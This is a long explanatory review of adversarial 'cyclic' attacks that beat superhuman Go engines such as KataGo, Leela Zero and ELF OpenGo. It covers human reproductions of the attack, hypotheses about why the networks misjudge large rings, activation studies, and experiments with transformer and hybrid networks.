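| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
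| JBXKata005, nine-stone handicap | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

In the handicap game, Pelrine's inner group had enemy stones around it from the start, and the finished encirclement of the bot's stones had many defects. The bot could have made those stones safe inside the encirclement or captured key stones, but did neither.

The game against KataGo at 100,000 visits includes a technique that should help against any engine. By move 95, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that filling the gap in the ring was Black's best move. Any strong engine is likely to find the best move, so a plan built on such moves depends less on one opponent's habits. PC Gamer also reports that Pelrine played in the corners to distract KataGo. This probably works because an engine that rates its ring as safe assigns no value to defending it, and will play almost any move that earns points elsewhere.

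### Reports of wins against other engines

Wang and colleagues write that other people have reproduced the human attack against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. They do not say how many games these people played or lost, or how much search the engines used.

The report about ELF OpenGo is the easiest to believe. The engine has a strong record against professionals, the trained adversary beat it five times, and anyone can download it and repeat the test.

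Gleave and colleagues point to one example game for Sai. Sai is also a less independent test than the others, because Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote Leela Zero, co-wrote the paper that introduced Sai.

Gleave and colleagues also cite a single game lost by FineArt, an engine owned by the Chinese company Tencent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* notes that FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source. Outsiders cannot keep such an engine at one version or return to that version later, so it is hard to tell whether FineArt was playing at full strength when it lost. If it was, this game is an example of an attack transferring from an open engine to a closed one.

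The evidence is weakest for Golaxy, another Chinese engine. The team's later lists of vulnerable engines include Golaxy but describe no game against it, and Wang and colleagues leave it off their list of human reproductions. The only other evidence is the video of test positions that Golaxy misjudged. Golaxy probably shares the weakness, but these sources do not establish that a person has beaten it.

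A single win doesn't establish a win rate, because nobody knows how many failed attempts came before it. But amateurs almost never beat a superhuman engine by normal play, so one genuine win that ends with the capture of a ring is good evidence that the attack is possible against that engine.

### Why a person can succeed where the program mostly fails

One experienced player who has watched both the adversary and human attackers thinks the adversary is overfitted to KataGo. A program is overfitted when it has learned details of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere.

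For most of a cyclic game the adversary is losing badly, and the target engine has many moves that keep it well ahead. The engines misjudge the same final positions, but they may choose differently among these nearly equal moves, some of which happen to spoil the trap. An attacker could follow a plan that leaves any opponent few ways to spoil the trap by accident, or one that leaves many ways that KataGo tends not to take. Training against KataGo alone favours the second plan whenever it wins more games against it, however badly that plan would do against another engine.

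Later in the game, the adversary also often blunders several times after reaching a winning position, giving the target chances to recover. KataGo seldom takes these chances, so the adversary never learns to avoid the blunders. Another engine may take one even if its evaluation never shows the danger. Human attackers usually close off every escape before continuing.

Pelrine's review of the adversary's losses to KataGo fits this account. In six of the ten games, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but the moves also looked like ordinary ways to finish off a won game. A very early KataGo network seems to have escaped similarly. It made many defensive moves when it was far ahead, whether or not they were needed, and some happened to save its group.

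Invented numbers show how quickly such accidents add up. Suppose that a plan works only if the target gives the expected reply at 20 points in the game, and that it does so each time with probability 0.87, independently of the other replies. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

$$0.87^{20} \approx 0.06$$

Now suppose that a person follows the same plan but can repair it after four out of five unexpected replies. The chance of getting past each point rises to $0.87 + 0.13 \times 0.8 = 0.974$, and the chance of getting past all 20 is

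$$0.974^{20} \approx 0.59$$

A fixed sequence that needed 90 exact replies at the same probability would almost never succeed. This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has counted the critical replies in a cyclic game or measured how often Leela Zero gives them, and 0.87 was chosen to give a result close to the program's actual win rate. It does show that win rates can differ greatly without a large difference in how badly the engines misjudge rings, since the target misjudges them equally in all three cases.

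Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. The adversary's search also predicted KataGo's replies even when the adversary was playing a different opponent, whereas a person can revise a wrong expectation after seeing a few moves.

Pelrine is also a far better Go player than the adversary, which ranked at about 17 kyu. A strong player is better at winning the local fights around a ring and at holding territory elsewhere, so part of Pelrine's success may come from general skill. To separate skill from understanding, someone would have to teach the strategy to weak players and count their wins against several engines. The closest evidence is a second-hand report in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that a 5-kyu player had successfully exploited the weakness in KataGo. That is an ordinary amateur rank, though still well above the adversary's. The player who proposed the overfitting explanation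 adds that most people are much less reliable with the attack than the adversary because they have practised less.

### Attacks that are harder to copy

Pelrine later tried three newer attacks by hand on a KataGo network from December 2023 that had been trained on cyclic positions. The team had trained two of the attacks against that network and the third, which builds a larger ring, against a network from May 2024. The results, described in *Positional adversarial training*, were mixed.

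Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win a game with one cyclic attack, at 512 visits. In the failed attempts, Pelrine could build and surround the ring, but KataGo defended in time. In the successful game, Pelrine disguised the final threat. Move 277 threatened to cut off and capture a "tail" of stones attached to the ring, and also filled one of the ring's liberties. The move was valuable enough that Black might have played it without planning to capture the ring. KataGo gave up the tail, then missed its last chance to save the ring and lost.

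The attack with the larger ring was much easier to learn. Pelrine failed twice and then won at 4,096 visits.

The third attack, which does not use a ring, leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating the board stops it from taking one back. This brings a dead enemy group back to life. Pelrine made the attack work only against KataGo without search. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never gave up the stones, although the positions looked right each time. The team suspects that the attack also depends on a fine balance between the values KataGo assigns to moves across the whole board, which a person cannot easily see or control.

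### Does adapting during play still count as zero-shot?

An attack can adapt to the opponent's moves within a game and still count as zero-shot transfer. The trained adversary also adapted this way, as any Go strategy must. In zero-shot transfer, the attacker cannot use the target to prepare the attack, which rules out learning from earlier games against it.

By that standard, a person's first game against a new engine can be zero-shot, but later games may not be. Someone who loses to Leela Zero, works out why and tries something else has adapted the attack to that engine, much as further training would adapt a program's attack. Pelrine's six wins in nine games may partly reflect this kind of learning, and the win after more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network almost certainly does.

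A Go expert may already know how an engine like Leela Zero tends to play, so even a first game is a less clean test of zero-shot transfer for a person than for a program. Pelrine's results are good evidence that the strategy transfers, but his win rate against Leela Zero is not a zero-shot rate and is not directly comparable to the program's 6.1%.

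## The error the engines share

In the cyclic games that Pelrine and the adversary won, the losing engine left a ring of its own stones undefended until it was too late. The attack can transfer only to engines that make this mistake. It should work widely if engines of this design generally learn the mistake, but other engines may not make it if it comes from a quirk of KataGo's training.

### What KataGo gets wrong during a game

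KataGo often remains nearly certain of winning until a move before its ring is captured. For much of the game this is reasonable, because a simple defensive move would still save the ring. Its first error is failing to detect that the ring needs defending. It then often keeps predicting a win after the last chance to save the ring has passed.

Wang and colleagues scored KataGo's predictions at 4,096 visits by their binary cross-entropy, $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability KataGo gave to the result that actually occurred. A 50% prediction scores 0.69, and a confident wrong prediction, with $q = 0.01$, scores 4.6. In the games KataGo lost, the average score stayed above the self-play average for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. The ring had probably been captured by then, since these games often continue long after the capture.

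### Why more search helps only partly

Of the ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win, it solved two at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Wang and colleagues also tested six positions in which the capture came three moves after the last chance to prevent it. KataGo solved none of these at 5,000 visits and five at 500,000, and it needed between 1 million and 2.5 million visits to solve the sixth. An experienced player can usually read three moves ahead at a glance.

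The search is slow because it relies on the network that made the mistake, both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. It also does not carry its findings from one line to another, so if both players first exchange moves elsewhere on the board, it has to find the same capture again.

Longer traps are therefore much harder for a search to find. If the search had to try five moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead would take 125 lines and eight moves about 390,000. A real search is more selective, but the number of lines it must examine grows in a similar way. This helps explain why a billion visits were not enough in the five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits.

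The adversary's win rate also falls as KataGo searches more, but that alone is weak evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary predicts a searching opponent less accurately, and KataGo might build fewer rings when it searches more. The tests on fixed positions avoid both problems, but they cover only sixteen positions.

### Wu's hypothesis: counting around a loop

Wu traces the error to the way the network learns to count liberties. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks. Each convolution computes new values for every point on the board from that point and its eight neighbours. Information about a liberty on the far side of a large group therefore has to pass from neighbour to neighbour through many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

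Under this constraint, an easy way to count is to pass running totals along the group in each direction. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour, so it sends a count of four to its western neighbour. Let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$. The count that stone $i$ sends to its neighbour $j$ at step $t$ is then

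$$m_{i\to j}^{(t)} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}^{(t-1)}$$

where the sum runs over the other stones of the group that touch $i$, and all counts start at zero. The estimate for the whole group at stone $i$ is its own liberties plus everything it receives:

$$L_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + \sum_{k} m_{k\to i}^{(t)}$$

Suppose that twenty black stones form the edge of a rectangle five points high and seven wide. A white group with two eyes is inside, and more white stones that Black cannot capture are outside. The black ring has three liberties, all on the outside, and cannot survive. Its stones are numbered clockwise from 0 at the top left corner to 19, and the liberties lie next to stones 4, 9 and 15.

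Replacing stone 10, the bottom right corner, with a white stone turns the other nineteen black stones into an open chain. They have the same three liberties and still cannot survive. The white group inside is still shut in, because it touches the corner only diagonally. The estimates at stone 0 develop as follows.

| Step | Open chain | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
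| 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 15 | 3 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 36 | 3 | 12 |

By step 9, each liberty has reached stone 0 by the shorter route, and both estimates are correct. Nothing more can arrive in the chain because it has two ends. In the ring, the liberty next to stone 9 arrives again from the other side at step 11. All three liberties have arrived twice by step 16, and they start arriving a third time at step 24. The counts do not record where they began, so the network cannot distinguish these repeat arrivals from new liberties.

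The largest Leela Zero network has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, according to *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 analysis of that network. Information can therefore travel up to 80 points, enough to raise the estimate in this example to 24. A real network is unlikely to count this exactly, but a lost group with 24 apparent liberties would look very safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. Programmers sometimes make the same mistake when they write a graph search that doesn't mark visited nodes, which works on trees but fails on loops. The correct method uses more of the network's capacity, and Wu thinks training does little to favour it. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. Small rings, such as the stones around a single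 eye, are very common, but a few layers are enough to recognise them.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, even if some details are wrong. Wu also pointed out that KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months after the developers added such positions to its training. This is good evidence that the network had seen too few rings, but the evaluations would also have changed if the network had been making some other mistake about rings.

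### The doubt about interior liberties

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questioned whether this could be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems where a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, since KataGo handles interior liberties well except when there is a large ring, where it consistently fails.

Wu illustrated the reply with three kinds of position. In the first, a group surrounds enemy stones and links back to itself. In the other two, the enemy stones are still surrounded, but a cut breaks the loop. KataGo consistently has trouble with the first kind but has none with the others. It makes no difference whether most of the liberties lie outside the ring or between the ring and the stones inside it.

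This answers the objection by showing that the error depends on the loop. It does not show that the network counts liberties twice, because any shortcut that works for ordinary groups but fails for loops would produce the same pattern.

KataGo's network also needs to count liberties less than the simple version of the hypothesis suggests, because a separate routine gives it liberty counts as input. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu argues that networks probably track something closer to what experts call fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group with two liberties may take three moves to capture if the opponent first has to make a protective connection. The plain counts do not include this extra move, so the network would have to compute it, and could still get it wrong for a group that forms a loop.

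Wu suspects that the network overcounts eyes in the same way, which would better explain its extreme confidence. A group with many liberties can still die if all the groups around it are alive, but a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. If the network counts part of an eye several times around the ring, it may evaluate the ring as having two eyes.

In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes another shortcut that fails on loops. An eye is usually false, and won't keep the group alive, if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. The stones around such an eye are often connected only through the eye, so the opponent can capture some of them separately. If the group forms a loop, those stones may also be connected around the other side of the loop. Two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive,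 in a shape called the two-headed dragon.

This rule would make a living ring look dead, whereas double counting makes a dying ring look safe. The general idea that the network relies on shortcuts that fail on loops therefore has better support than any specific account of how it counts. Wu says in the interview that people are still not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

KataGo's network complicates the telephone picture because it is not purely local. Wu added components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer. These components did not prevent the error, perhaps because a summary of the whole board does not show which liberties belong to which group. KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which complicates the picture further because any running count would have to cross gaps that the owner could still close.

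### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in KataGo's activations, the numbers each layer computes when the network evaluates a position. In the 2022 network, each main layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. They ran the network without search on pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring.

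They built one pair of boards by hand, took another from a game a team member had played against KataGo, and adapted a third from one of the adversary's games. They broke the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone by one point. These changes did not affect which groups were alive, who was ahead or what the best move was. But in the first two pairs, where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

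At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the boards in a pair, across the whole board. Earlier layers showed no comparable difference. The two clearest, which the researchers label M4 and K15, also stood out in the third pair, but more faintly. The ring in that pair was alive, so the network had less to get wrong. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position in which the loop was already broken, and the two channels did not stand out.

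The team also compared the 2022 KataGo network with four earlier and four later versions on one of the ring positions. The two latest versions had trained on cyclic positions, and their activations differed from the 2022 network's far more than the others' did. The difference was small up to about layer 11 and clear from about layer 21. At layer 26, training on cyclic positions had changed the same channels as breaking the ring did, and in a similar way.

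The match suggests that these channels are related to the error, but not that they cause it. Wang and colleagues note that the error may not originate in layer 26, because the versions start to diverge several layers earlier. The channels may just reflect the network's overall estimate of who is winning. That would explain why they change across the whole board, not just along the ring, why their sign depends on whose turn it is, and why the difference is smaller when the ring is alive. Nothing in the results shows a liberty count growing as it goes round the loop.

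A stronger test would copy the activations at M4 and K15 from the board with the broken ring into the network as it processes the complete ring, and check whether the evaluation improves. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used this method, called activation patching, to study how Leela Zero reads ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board until it hits the edge or reaches friendly stones.

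The researchers made 50 pairs of ladder positions, one with and one without a stone that would let the group escape. Adding this stone cut the typical probability of the chasing move from about 40% to 3%. Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers reproduced 80% of the effect, measured in log probability. The next most important channel accounted for 16%. This shows that channel 118 helps determine how Leela Zero judges ladders, but the study did not examine rings.

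The activation study of rings covered only KataGo. The evidence that other engines share the error comes from their games and from test positions such as Wu's. Wu thinks the misjudgement transfers very well even when the attack does not. Wu adds that engines that try to win by as many points as possible may be easier to attack, because they tend to ignore more of the opponent's moves. This evidence does not show whether the engines reach the same wrong answer by the same internal steps. Running the researchers' pairs of positions through Leela Zero would be a simple first check.

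Gleave and colleagues planned further work on the mechanism, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced the error inside a Go engine. The methods in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) could be used to do so. The paper combines patching with linear probes, which test whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers could probe KataGo for an inflated liberty or eye count, then use patching to test whether that count affects the evaluation.

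*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024), the closest recent work on rings, measures the error without explaining it. Ju and colleagues trained a purely convolutional network on a million human games and tested it on 24 of the cyclic adversary's games. By their measure, the attack had a 70% probability of success against this network and a 24% probability against one that also contained transformer blocks, which can relate distant points directly.

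### Older weaknesses in several engines

Go engines had trouble with other large patterns before anyone built a cyclic attack. Ladders are among the first tactics that beginners learn, and their result can depend on a single stone on the far side of the board, dozens of moves away. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. Wang and colleagues report the same problem in many engines, sometimes with thousands of playouts per move. KataGo avoids the problem by using a separate routine to work out ladders and give the network the result.

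Engines have also misjudged large groups that are not rings. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes an early network, trained to predict experts' moves, that sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether large groups were alive. A user in the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?* shows a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% but, even at 10,000 playouts, missed the danger of filling one of its own liberties. Wu cites other positions in which Leela Zero fails to recognize that a large group is one move from capture, and concludes that these networks learn a patchwork of shortcuts instead of a general method of counting.

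Before it settled on rings, the adversary exploited a similar weakness in attacks on large groups. KataGo, playing without search, often lost these games by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups. The liberty counts in its input had evidently not fully solved the problem.

Some older weaknesses were harder to exploit. Several engines misplayed complicated openings such as the flying dagger, but only in particular sequences. Copying the engine's moves on the opposite side of the board occasionally wins, but over a long game the engine usually finds a good move that also breaks the symmetry.

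These cases make it more plausible that engines with similar networks and training learn similar shortcuts, as Tony Wang suggested in the LessWrong discussion. They do not specifically support double counting, because ladders are difficult due to distant stones across empty board, not a loop. Wang and colleagues consider the ring more serious than the older weaknesses because it consistently gives the attacker a winning advantage, even against heavy search, without a fixed sequence of moves.

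## Is the common cause the network design or self-play?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have similar networks and learn in similar ways, so either the design or the training could explain why they misjudge the same rings. Under David Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis, the design is largely responsible, because convolutions pass information only between neighbouring points. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by building a strong engine on a different kind of network. The new engine had the same flaw, and they concluded that self-play or a limitation of deep learning in general is more likely the cause.

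### The argument by elimination

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cyclic attacks work against many engines, including KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.
2. One cause that these engines share is more likely than a separate cause in each.
3. The engines share convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style self-play.
4. An engine without a convolutional network also loses to cyclic attacks.
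5. Self-play, or deep learning in general, is therefore a likelier cause than convolutions.

The evidence for the first step is weak for some engines, such as Golaxy, but strong for Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. The second step is also hard to dispute, because these engines all copy one published design and are unlikely to have developed the same flaw from separate causes.

However, that common ancestry weakens the third step, because engines that copy one design share much more than two features. They all choose moves with the same kind of search, train a value output to predict the winner, and learn from sensible games in which large rings hardly occur. Any of these could also be the common cause, so ruling out either the network design or self-play isn't enough to implicate the other.

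### Convolution and attention

Each convolution combines only neighbouring points, so information must pass through at least 18 convolutions to cross a 19×19 board. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, explains that this might matter because a ring can be larger than the area a convolutional network takes in at once.

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, uses attention instead. A vision transformer is a version for images, which it divides into small square patches. The network describes each patch $i$ by a list of numbers, from which it computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $u_i$. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$:

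$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,u_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the queries and keys, and $y_i$ is the result for patch $i$. The weights add up to one, so each result is a weighted average of values from the whole board, and a single layer can connect opposite corners as easily as neighbouring patches.

Attention should make it easier for a network to process a whole ring at once, but the network still has to learn which stones are connected. It might do so by following a group from stone to stone, much as a convolutional network does, so it could still misjudge the ring. David Wu wrote before the experiment that the result could go either way.

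### Building a transformer engine

Tseng and colleagues kept KataGo's search, inputs and output layers, and replaced only the main body of the network with a transformer. The transformer has 16 layers and about 29 million parameters, compared with 47 million in the 2022 KataGo network. It divides the board into 2×2 patches, so a 19×19 board padded with an extra row and column has 100 patches.

The engine learned only from self-play games, because a transformer trained on KataGo's games could have picked up KataGo's mistakes. The researchers started with a 4-layer network, then moved to 8 and 16 layers. Each larger network trained first on the games of the smaller ones and then on its own. They also raised the search during training from 600 visits per move to 2,000. Training took 563 GPU-days in total, less than 3% of their estimate for the 2022 KataGo network.

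A small convolutional network, trained as a control with nearly the same settings, was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer despite having only a fifth of the parameters. Plain transformers of this size therefore seem to learn Go less efficiently than convolutional ones. Judging by its games against KataGo and human players, the 16-layer engine needs about 32,768 visits to play at the level of the best humans, while the 2022 KataGo network is already superhuman at 128 visits.

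### Cyclic attacks on the transformer engine

The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues compare this with its results against other engines, such as its 3.5% win rate against ELF OpenGo. The percentages are close, but ELF OpenGo searched as much as it had against the professionals, whereas the transformer engine had a sixty-fourth of the visits it needs to match the best humans.

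The paper's ratings suggest roughly how much weaker this made the engine. Doubling the visits from 32,768 to 65,536 raises its rating by about 110 points. If each of the six doublings between 512 and 32,768 visits adds at least as much, the engine was more than 600 points below the best human when it lost those games. The 2.5% therefore shows zero-shot transfer to a transformer engine, but not to a superhuman one.

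It is still good evidence of a shared flaw, because a player of the adversary's ordinary strength would have almost no chance at this level either. In the eight sample games on *Vision transformer*, the adversary wins four by 86.5 to 130.5 points and loses four by 261.5 to 337.5. These scores suggest that it gives up most of the board and relies on one capture to win, as it does against KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer engine. The fine-tuned attack won 78% of its games when the engine used 65,536 visits, a setting they estimate to be superhuman. This shows that the flaw persists at that setting, although an attack fine-tuned against its target is not an example of zero-shot transfer.

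Fine-tuning the adversary took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the computation used to train the target engine, and the original adversary had already used about four times that engine's training computation. This is much weaker evidence than the attack on KataGo that an engine can be beaten with little computation. The two attacks are linked because the adversary wins with a ring in both.

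In one of these games, the adversary has a group in place by move 49 that the engine later surrounds. The engine completes its ring around this group on move 248 and captures the group on move 255, which should have made the ring safe. The adversary then builds a second group in the space left by the capture. From move 283 the engine can no longer save its ring, and the adversary captures it on move 335.

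These games look different from those against KataGo. The board is crowded, with the adversary's stones low around the edges and the engine's ring in a huge central area. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a reader who had suspected that convolutions were the cause conceded the point but wondered whether the original form of the attack might still be specific to them. David Wu replied that the particular variant an adversary finds means little. Rings can differ in their size, their eyes, the state of the group inside and the liberties of every nearby group, among other things. Once an adversary finds a variant that works, it gains little by searching for others.

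The control network supports Wu's reply. This convolutional network was highly vulnerable to the adversary fine-tuned against the transformer, although that adversary had never trained against it. The attack therefore does not depend on anything specific to transformers. However, the adversary was first trained to attack KataGo, so some of its success against the control network may come from that earlier training.

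Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer engine by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than any of the three attacks on the December 2023 KataGo network. Playing White, Pelrine had a loosely surrounded square group in place by move 56. Pelrine then gave the groups around the future ring plenty of liberties, so that the engine would have to respond early to capture its way out. From about move 176, Pelrine filled the ring's liberties and pressed the engine to make the last connections that closed it. The ring was lost after move 208, and the engine resigned at move 244. The win does not count as zero-shot because Pelrine took the shape of the inner group from the original adversary's wins against this engine.

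### What the experiment rules out

The engine does not do much better on small boards. The fine-tuned adversary still beats it on 13×13 boards, while KataGo's weakness to the original adversary begins at 12×12. This is evidence against one possible objection, that 16 layers are too few to work out a large ring even with attention, because there is less to work out on a small board.

Tseng and colleagues also built an 11×11 position in which Black is winning but the engine, at 512 visits, estimates White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When they swap one stone to break the ring, the estimate falls to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits the engine also evaluates the position with the ring correctly, so more search corrects this mistake. The researchers doubt that a few more layers would make the engine safe, though they accept that a much deeper transformer might be.

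More training did not help either. The transformer and the control network became vulnerable early on, and their weakness to the original adversary grew as they got stronger. The weakness almost disappeared whenever the researchers switched to a larger transformer, which starts from random weights, but it returned quickly as the new network trained on the old network's games. The control network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, so attention may give a little protection.

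The experiment shows that an engine can develop the flaw without a convolutional network. *Vision transformer* says that this rules out convolutions as the root cause, but they could still make the flaw more likely or more severe, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about self-play in particular. The transformer engine was trained with KataGo's recipe, so it shares KataGo's search, input features and training targets as well as self-play. A direct test of self-play would keep the network design the same and change the training.

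### A hybrid network trained on human games

The closest thing to such a test is the comparison, mentioned earlier, between a purely convolutional network and a hybrid that also contains transformer blocks. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024; not David Wu) designed the hybrid to take better account of the whole board. On 19×19 boards, both networks have ten blocks, and three of the hybrid's are transformers. Self-play on the full board would have taken too much computation, so both learned from games between strong amateurs.

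The original cyclic adversary played both networks from 24 positions that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The hybrid lost to the attack about a third as often as the convolutional network. Ju and colleagues list the results for each position in the later version of the same paper. The hybrid did better in all 24, but the gap varied widely. In one position the hybrid lost 0% of its games and the convolutional network lost 70%, while in another they lost 16.7% and 20%.

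| Main body of the network | Training games | Attack and starting point | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (2022 KataGo) | Self-play | Trained on this engine, empty board, 4,096 visits | 97.3% |
| Transformer | Self-play | Original adversary, empty board, 512 visits | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Self-play | Fine-tuned adversary, empty board, 65,536 visits | 78% |
| Convolutional, 10 blocks | Human games | Original adversary, ring already on the board | 70.4% |
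| Hybrid, 10 blocks | Human games | Original adversary, ring already on the board | 23.9% |

The last two rows are not comparable with the others, because the adversary did not have to lure its opponent into building a ring. It beat the convolutional network in most games when it could skip this first stage of the attack, although it had never trained against either network. Its low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may therefore come mainly from the difficulty of getting a new opponent to build the ring. This comparison is loose, because the ten-block network is much weaker than those engines.

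The result also weakens the case that self-play causes the flaw. A network trained only on human games lost in the same way, so self-play is no more necessary for the flaw than convolutions are. People rarely build large rings in serious games, so human game records leave much the same gap in a network's training as self-play does. The network was only modestly strong and might have lost some of the games for ordinary reasons, but Wu and colleagues also measured its predictions of who would own the ring's stones at the end, and these were clearly wrong.

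On this scale, a correct prediction scores 0, a completely undecided one scores 1 and a confident wrong one scores 4. The convolutional network averaged 2.58, so it was usually wrong, often with high confidence. The hybrid averaged 1.07, which is no better than undecided predictions in every game, although its scores for single games ranged from almost 0 to 3.19.

Both networks learned from the same games, so the gap between them must come from their design. This is the best available evidence that network design matters, and it suggests that the transformer experiment did not settle the question. A pure transformer may be a poor way to use attention in Go. In a separate test on 9×9 boards, Ju and colleagues found that a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.9% of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 60.8% for the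 best hybrid.

Wu and colleagues expect that self-play training would make the hybrid even more robust, but they did not try it on the full board. Tseng and colleagues suspect nearly the opposite.

### Why self-play can leave a gap

In theory, self-play can produce a player that nobody can exploit. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that a simple form of repeated play leads to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, in any finite two-player zero-sum game. In each round, both players choose their best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, and their average strategies approach the equilibrium.

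Both players can see everything in Go, so perfect play has an even simpler description. Let $v^*(s)$ be the true value of position $s$ for the player to move, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. Then

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \bigl[-v^*(s_a)\bigr]$$

because a position is as good as its best move, and what is good for one player is bad for the other. An engine that knew these values for every position would be unexploitable. Self-play would eventually find them if the engine stored each position separately and kept trying every move in every position. Real engines cannot do either. They estimate the value of most positions from others that look similar, and they concentrate on moves that already seem good.

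Rare positions therefore have little influence on what the network learns. David Wu's upper estimate is that large rings occur in one game in a thousand. Even if an engine lost every one of these games, the flaw would lower its overall win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than one Elo point. The engine could improve for years without fixing it. But an adversary that creates a ring in nearly every game can use the same flaw to win nearly every time.

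Self-play may also reinforce the mistake. If Black has a doomed ring but both copies of the engine evaluate it as safe, White has no reason to try to capture it. Black may then go on to win, and the network learns from the result that such rings are safe. Random moves seldom correct this. If the capture takes five moves in a row that look pointless, and White tries each with a probability of one in fifty, White will play the whole sequence about once in 300 million attempts. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

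KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from special positions that rarely arise otherwise, including the "flying dagger" opening that earlier engines misplayed. The transformer engine trained without these positions, and it lost a game to the professional Ryan Li after misplaying that opening. This was only one game and not a planned test, but it also suggests that self-play leaves similar weaknesses in engines with different networks unless someone corrects them by hand.

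A lack of experience with rings cannot be the whole explanation. Human amateurs rarely meet large rings either, but they deal with them easily because they can apply what they know about ordinary groups. KataGo's developers have added ring positions to its training since 2022, and new variants of the attack still work. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, David Wu says both that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them well enough.

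This combined explanation fits the results better than self-play or convolutions alone. The training games determine which positions the network has to extrapolate to, and the network's design affects how it extrapolates. Tseng and colleagues leave room for this view by naming deep learning in general as an alternative explanation to self-play.

### An attack on another self-play engine

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) tested more generally whether strong players have such gaps. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in a large game, so they used search and reinforcement learning to train an opponent to do as well as it could against one fixed player. In small games, where the exact figure can be calculated, their estimates converged to it.

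In Go, this method produced the adversary that beat the private replica of AlphaZero. The usual komi makes draws impossible, so two perfect players who took each colour equally often would each win half their games. The adversary won 65% of its games at 800 visits, so the replica falls at least 15 percentage points short of perfect play against its worst opponent.

The result shows that self-play left a second engine, trained by a different team, open to exploitation. It does not distinguish between the explanations for the ring, because the second engine, a replica of AlphaZero, uses both a convolutional network and self-play, like the first engine. The win rates also do not show which mistake the replica made.

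### Training against varied opponents

If an engine is vulnerable because it trains only against copies of itself, the obvious remedy is to give it other opponents. Tseng and colleagues suggest two existing methods that might find strategies like the cyclic attack during training and teach the engine to resist them.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) builds a collection of players. In each round, it computes a mixture of the current players, trains a new player to beat that mixture, and adds the new player to the collection. Training rewards the new player for finding weaknesses that no earlier player would have tried to exploit. Wang and colleagues found the cyclic attack in a similar way, by training an opponent against a frozen engine, so PSRO could plausibly find it too.

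The compute required would be a serious obstacle. When Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times as much as the defenders. At that average, fifty attackers would take about 28,000 GPU-days, more than their estimate for the entire training of the 2022 KataGo network. Their nine rounds roughly approximated PSRO, and a newly trained adversary still beat the final defender with a ring.

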